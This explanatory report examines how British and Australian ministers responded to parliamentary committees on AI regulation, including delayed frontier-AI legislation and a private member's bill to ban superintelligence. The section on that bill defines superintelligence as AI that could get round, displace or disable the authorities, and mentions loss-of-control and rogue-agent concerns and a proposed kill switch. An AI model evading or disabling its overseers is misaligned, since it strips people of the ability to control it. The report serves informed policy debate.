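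Under the present arrangement, the developer might well wait. OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October that they would act on a convincing warning. But the developer in this case thinks it has already solved the problem, and voluntary cooperation provides no way to settle a disagreement about safety between a company and the government. Ministers could use the time until Monday to advise businesses to strengthen their defences.

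An institute that was also the regulator could order a delay within hours. The developer's lawyers would then ask for the institute's test results, and its scientists might spend the rest of the week defending their work instead of checking whether the new filters worked. A separate regulator would need a day or two to understand the evidence and compare it with the limits. It could save most of that time if the institute had to report serious results as soon as they appeared.

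Prior approval, which the human rights committee proposes for high-risk systems, would remove the emergency because the developer could not release the model on Monday without permission. A slow review would then cost the company money but leave the public no worse off. This would work only if the law classed the model as high-risk. The committee was thinking of harm to human rights, and a developer could argue that an unreleased general-purpose model had not threatened anyone's rights.

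Appeals are difficult in so short a time. In a judicial review, the High Court normally considers whether a public body acted lawfully and reasonably, and does not reassess the scientific evidence. A specialist tribunal could examine the evidence more fully, but it would need experts too. Anthropic has suggested a different procedure for the United States, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

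That would protect a developer from a careless official. It would also make this case hard to win, because a simulated attack does not show how many real companies would suffer or what it would cost them, and officials would have a week to estimate both. A British law could let the regulator immediately impose a short delay that would lapse unless a tribunal confirmed it. The developer would get a prompt hearing, and the model would stay unreleased until then.

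In such a case, an annual report might not tell MPs about the order until many months later. Immediate publication could show attackers what the model can do. The law could instead require the regulator to inform a committee's chair in confidence within a few days, without the technical details, and to publish an account once the danger had passed. It should require the same when the regulator receives a serious warning but allows the release. Otherwise MPs would hear about the delays but might never learn of the risks officials had accepted.

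## Do governments act on committees' recommendations?

Governments act on some recommendations, and more readily on small ones. The main British study found that ministers accepted about 40% of recommendations, but acceptance does not always lead to action. In January 2025 British ministers told a committee that they would legislate on the most powerful AI models, and by early December 2026 they had not introduced a bill. Australian ministers took 16 months to answer a Senate committee on AI, then announced several of another committee's ideas 29 days after receiving them.

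### Why influence is hard to measure

To measure a committee's influence, a researcher would have to know what ministers would have done without it. Often they would have done the same thing. In May 2024 the Commons science committee recommended that all public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of the algorithms and AI systems that government uses. *Governance of AI* (Whittaker) reports that ministers replied that they were already introducing it in central departments and about 85 other bodies. Before the committee reported, the previous government had told departments to use the register. A researcher could fairly record this recommendation as accepted, but the committee did not cause the policy.

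Ministers may take up an idea without crediting the committee, sometimes years after rejecting it. The government's formal replies don't show this, or the plans that officials quietly drop because they would not want to defend them at a hearing. Ministers can also accept a recommendation and never carry it out, since a committee cannot enforce a promise.

Caygill, who reviews the research, reports that scholars were already objecting in 1985 to treating government acceptance of recommendations as a simple measure of committees' impact. In 1993 Hawes found that government went on to accept 60% of committees' recommendations on environmental policy, but he concluded that the committees' influence was not always direct or visible and could take a long time.

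### What Russell and Benton counted

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, of University College London, made the best-known attempt to count committees' recommendations. Working with Commons staff, they studied seven departmental committees over the years 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. They estimated that Commons select committees had produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in that time and made about 19,000 recommendations to central government, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*.

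The researchers classified each recommendation by what it asked for, how large a change it would be, and whether it concerned one of the government's flagship policies. They then compared the recommendations with the government's replies and looked for evidence of what the government did afterwards.

The government accepted around 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. These were not necessarily the same ones, because a government can fail to implement a recommendation it accepted or later implement one it rejected. About 40% of recommendations asked for only a small change or for ministers to continue what they were doing, so a committee could raise its success rate by asking for little. More impressively, about a third of the calls for significant change succeeded.

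Russell and Benton also found seven kinds of influence that their count could not capture. For example, committees brought evidence together and made departments explain themselves to each other, and officials behaved more carefully because they feared a committee's questions. These effects may matter more than the 40%, but the evidence for them comes mainly from interviews with insiders, who have their own reasons to think committees important or unimportant.

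The study's figures are also old. In 2010 the Commons began electing the chairs of most select committees, whom party managers had largely chosen before. A 2015 Institute for Government study, quoted by Marsh (2017), found that election had given opposition chairs greater legitimacy to pursue their own programmes. Committees' press mentions also rose to between two and a half and three times the 2010 level within four years, according to Civil Service World's *the increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees*. More press coverage does not show that ministers changed their minds, however, and Russell and Benton had warned that committees could end up chasing headlines.

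Committees with elected chairs still had difficulty influencing flagship policies. Between 2010 and 2015 the Commons Justice Committee changed penal policy several times, mostly through niche or self-initiated inquiries. It had less effect when it examined the government's main reforms. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, which was a fairly specialised subject when the science committee opened its inquiry in 2022 and now has a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister. MPs will get more public attention than they did then, but ministers will also have stronger views.

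### Britain's promised law

British ministers normally have two months to answer a select committee. They took about eleven weeks to reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report of August 2023, and they did not commit to the bill the committee wanted. The final report came out on 28 May 2024, five weeks before a general election, and the committee said its conclusions applied to whoever was in government afterwards. Labour won, and the new ministers replied on 10 January 2025, 227 days after the report.

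The UK government answered all 62 of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's recommendations. The committee had asked the government to be ready to legislate. Ministers went further, and Whittaker reports that they intended to legislate to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes the planned rules as binding and adds that ministers would "shortly" consult on them. The consultation was expected in spring 2025.

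This apparent success was probably not due to the committee, because ministers were describing a policy they already had. Labour had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models in its June 2024 manifesto. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the session, included the promise in almost the same words that ministers later used in their reply to the committee.

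The consultation had not taken place by the end of spring 2025. In October a peer asked what powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI as they prepared legislation. Baroness Lloyd replied in November that the possibility of such AI must be taken seriously, but that AI was "already regulated in the UK". In May 2026, when an MP asked how the government was ensuring responsible development, Kanishka Narayan again mentioned regulation at the point of use but no duties on developers, according to Westminster Brief.

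Some peers had lost patience by then. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Holmes called for an AI regulation bill "now", to benefit investors and innovators as well as citizens. By September, Andy Burnham's government had still made no progress on a bill, according to Mondaq, which does not expect another King's Speech until late 2027 at the earliest. Ministers could act sooner, because they can introduce a bill that was not in a King's Speech. Their own disagreements may be a bigger obstacle than the timetable. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

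In the same reply, ministers also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they have not done either. Even that might not have given the institute a right to examine models, because the stated purpose was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. When the committee asked for details of models that the institute had been unable to access, ministers said that much of the information was commercially sensitive and they could not publish it.

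Under Russell and Benton's method, the promise of legislation would count as accepted but not implemented. That could change if ministers pass a law in 2027. Even then, it would be hard to give the May 2024 report much of the credit, because the hacking incidents of July 2026 and the later committees would be at least as likely to have prompted the law.

### Sixteen months in Australia

The Australian government is supposed to answer Senate committees within three months. It answered the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report, and by then it had already settled the main question. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explains that the government abandoned its plan for compulsory "guardrails" on high-risk AI in the National AI Plan of December 2025. That decision left no place for the single law that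 the senators wanted.

The form of the reply also makes the committee's influence difficult to assess. The Australian Government grouped the recommendations by theme and answered seven of the thirteen together, along with several from the interim report and individual senators, in one long account of its work on safety. It did not explicitly accept or reject the proposed single act, but effectively refused it by writing that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks.

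The government's answer on workplaces was even vaguer. The senators wanted safety law to cover the risks of AI at work. The government replied that a review of the model safety laws was considering the subject and would pass any recommendations to the responsible ministers. One researcher might record that as partial acceptance and another as no answer.

Hunter Jay, a software engineer who had sent evidence to the inquiry, complained that ministers ignored two dangers, the misuse of very capable models and loss of control over them. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay points out that the head of Anthropic was in Canberra warning the government about cyber and biological risks on the day it published its reply. The complaint about misuse is a little unfair, because the government did mention AI's effect on national security risks and a group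 of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. Jay is more persuasive about loss of control, although the senators had been asked to study the adoption of AI and had not made that danger their main subject either.

### Twenty-nine days

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence seems to have had far more success. It sent its letter to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October 2026, and on 10 November he announced compulsory safety rules for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman, the government said the measures were aligned with the committee's early recommendations. Ministers had an obvious reason to say so, because a senior opposition senator had signed the letter. At least three things other than the letter could explain the measures.

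| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's letter | It called for independent experts inside AI companies and deadlines for reporting incidents, and ministers announced similar duties | Why ministers added a new regulator, and left out early access for the Signals Directorate |
| The Medicare incident | It became public in September, before the letter, and ministers called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate | Why ministers chose independent evaluation as well as a duty to report |
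| The rapid review | Ministers accepted its 18 recommendations on the day of the announcement, including one to consider compulsory reporting | Why the new duties go well beyond reporting |
| Legislation already in preparation | Ministers had said before the letter that they aimed to introduce a bill on frontier models by the end of the year | Which duties the bill would have contained without the incident |

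The last explanation rules out the strongest claim for the letter, that the committee persuaded ministers to legislate. UA.News, summarising an ABC report on the letter, notes that the government had previously set that target and expected Parliament to pass the legislation early in 2027. In *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026), Albanese says officials were already writing AI bills and would put the new regulator into them.

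The Medicare incident probably had the most influence on what the rules would cover. OpenAI did not warn the government about the June intrusion until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). After that, a minister probably didn't need a committee to suggest a duty to report incidents promptly. The incident also explains much of the letter and all of the rapid review, so similarities among the rules, the letter and the review are weak evidence that one influenced another.

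A better test is whether ministers adopted unusual ideas. They left out the letter's Signals Directorate condition, which few others were proposing and whose adoption would have been a good sign that they were following the letter. The rapid review also made an unusual proposal, a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Ministers accepted that recommendation, though only as a change to consider, which is slightly stronger evidence that the review influenced them.

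The letter may have made the bill easier to pass, even if the committee added little to its contents, because Albanese could announce strict rules knowing that the opposition's deputy chair had already supported much the same thing. If the government vetted the letter, as the complaint alleged, the similarities between the texts are even weaker evidence of the committee's influence, since the letter might already have reflected ministers' views.

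The committee obtained an announcement within 29 days, but there is no draft bill or starting date, so Australia is roughly where Britain was in January 2025. Australia's promise looks more secure because officials are already drafting the bill and a recent intrusion gives ministers a reason to finish it.

### What legislators do when ministers do not act

A British MP can introduce a private member's bill without waiting for the government to act. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, did so on 8 September 2026. His *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill and published the text.

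The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by getting round, displacing or disabling the authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would be unsafe to wait and see whether a finished system met that definition, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to building one. These powers would matter more in practice than the ban, and would be harder to draft fairly, because ordinary AI companies use many of the same resources. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

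On the day Sobel introduced his bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the British government had said it would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to change his mind. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

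The bill had little chance of becoming law without the government's help. Private members' bills very rarely become law because the Commons gives them so little time, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. The Commons considers them on only 13 Fridays in a session, and bills from the MPs who did best in an annual ballot come first. When time runs out, a single MP can block any remaining bill by calling out "object".

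Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November, but it does not seem to have had one. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the Commons' first on the subject. That would be wrong if MPs had properly debated a ban on superintelligence the week before. The bill may still formally be before Parliament, but it has no realistic chance of progressing unless ministers give it parliamentary time.

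Sobel wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", though he did not claim that it would pass. By that standard it achieved something, because ministers had to state their position in public and they left room for a narrower law. They might have done so anyway, given what had happened in July. Sobel also counted more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition that wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

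An MP can instead try to amend a government bill, which has guaranteed time and a minister who must answer. Sobel tried this with an AI "kill switch", a power to shut systems down in an emergency. The amendment would also have put a definition of superintelligence into law, possibly for the first time, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The government rejected the kill switch. Amendments must also fit the subject of the bill, so an MP cannot use one to create a complete system of AI regulation.

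Peers can introduce bills as well. Lord Holmes got his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill through the Lords in May 2024, but the general election stopped it in the Commons. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after its first reading that day.

### The British reports of autumn 2026

Ministers had two months to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but that period ended in November without the commitments the committee wanted. Caygill recounts Tolley's 2009 finding that ministers mostly did not consider the committee's views while drafting legislation, and that the committee could not stop them from passing their bills. Tolley's research concerned the committee's scrutiny of other people's bills. The committee now wants ministers to write a new bill, which is harder to obtain.

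Ministers have until about mid-January 2027 to reply to the business committee. The closest they have come to answering so far is what Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November. The business committee had given ministers three months to publish their aims for the G20 presidency, and he set out four principles within about two weeks. They include quick incident reporting and independent checks, according to 10 Downing Street, and both ideas are in the business committee's report.

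The speed is not good evidence that Burnham was following the committee's advice, because UK AISI's warning had reached him the day before and any government would need a plan for the G20. His principles also depend on an international agreement, which the committee did not want Britain to wait for. G20 leaders do not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, The Straits Times reported. He did not commit the government to the AI Safety and Security Bill.

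If ministers promise a bill in January, MPs will need a way to check that they publish it. In 2020 the Commons health committee proposed a panel of independent experts to evaluate the government's progress on its commitments. The business committee could do the same for AI, or ask ministers for a publication date and call them back once that date has passed. The quarterly reports that the science committee requested in 2024 would have shown by the summer of 2025 that the promised consultation was late.
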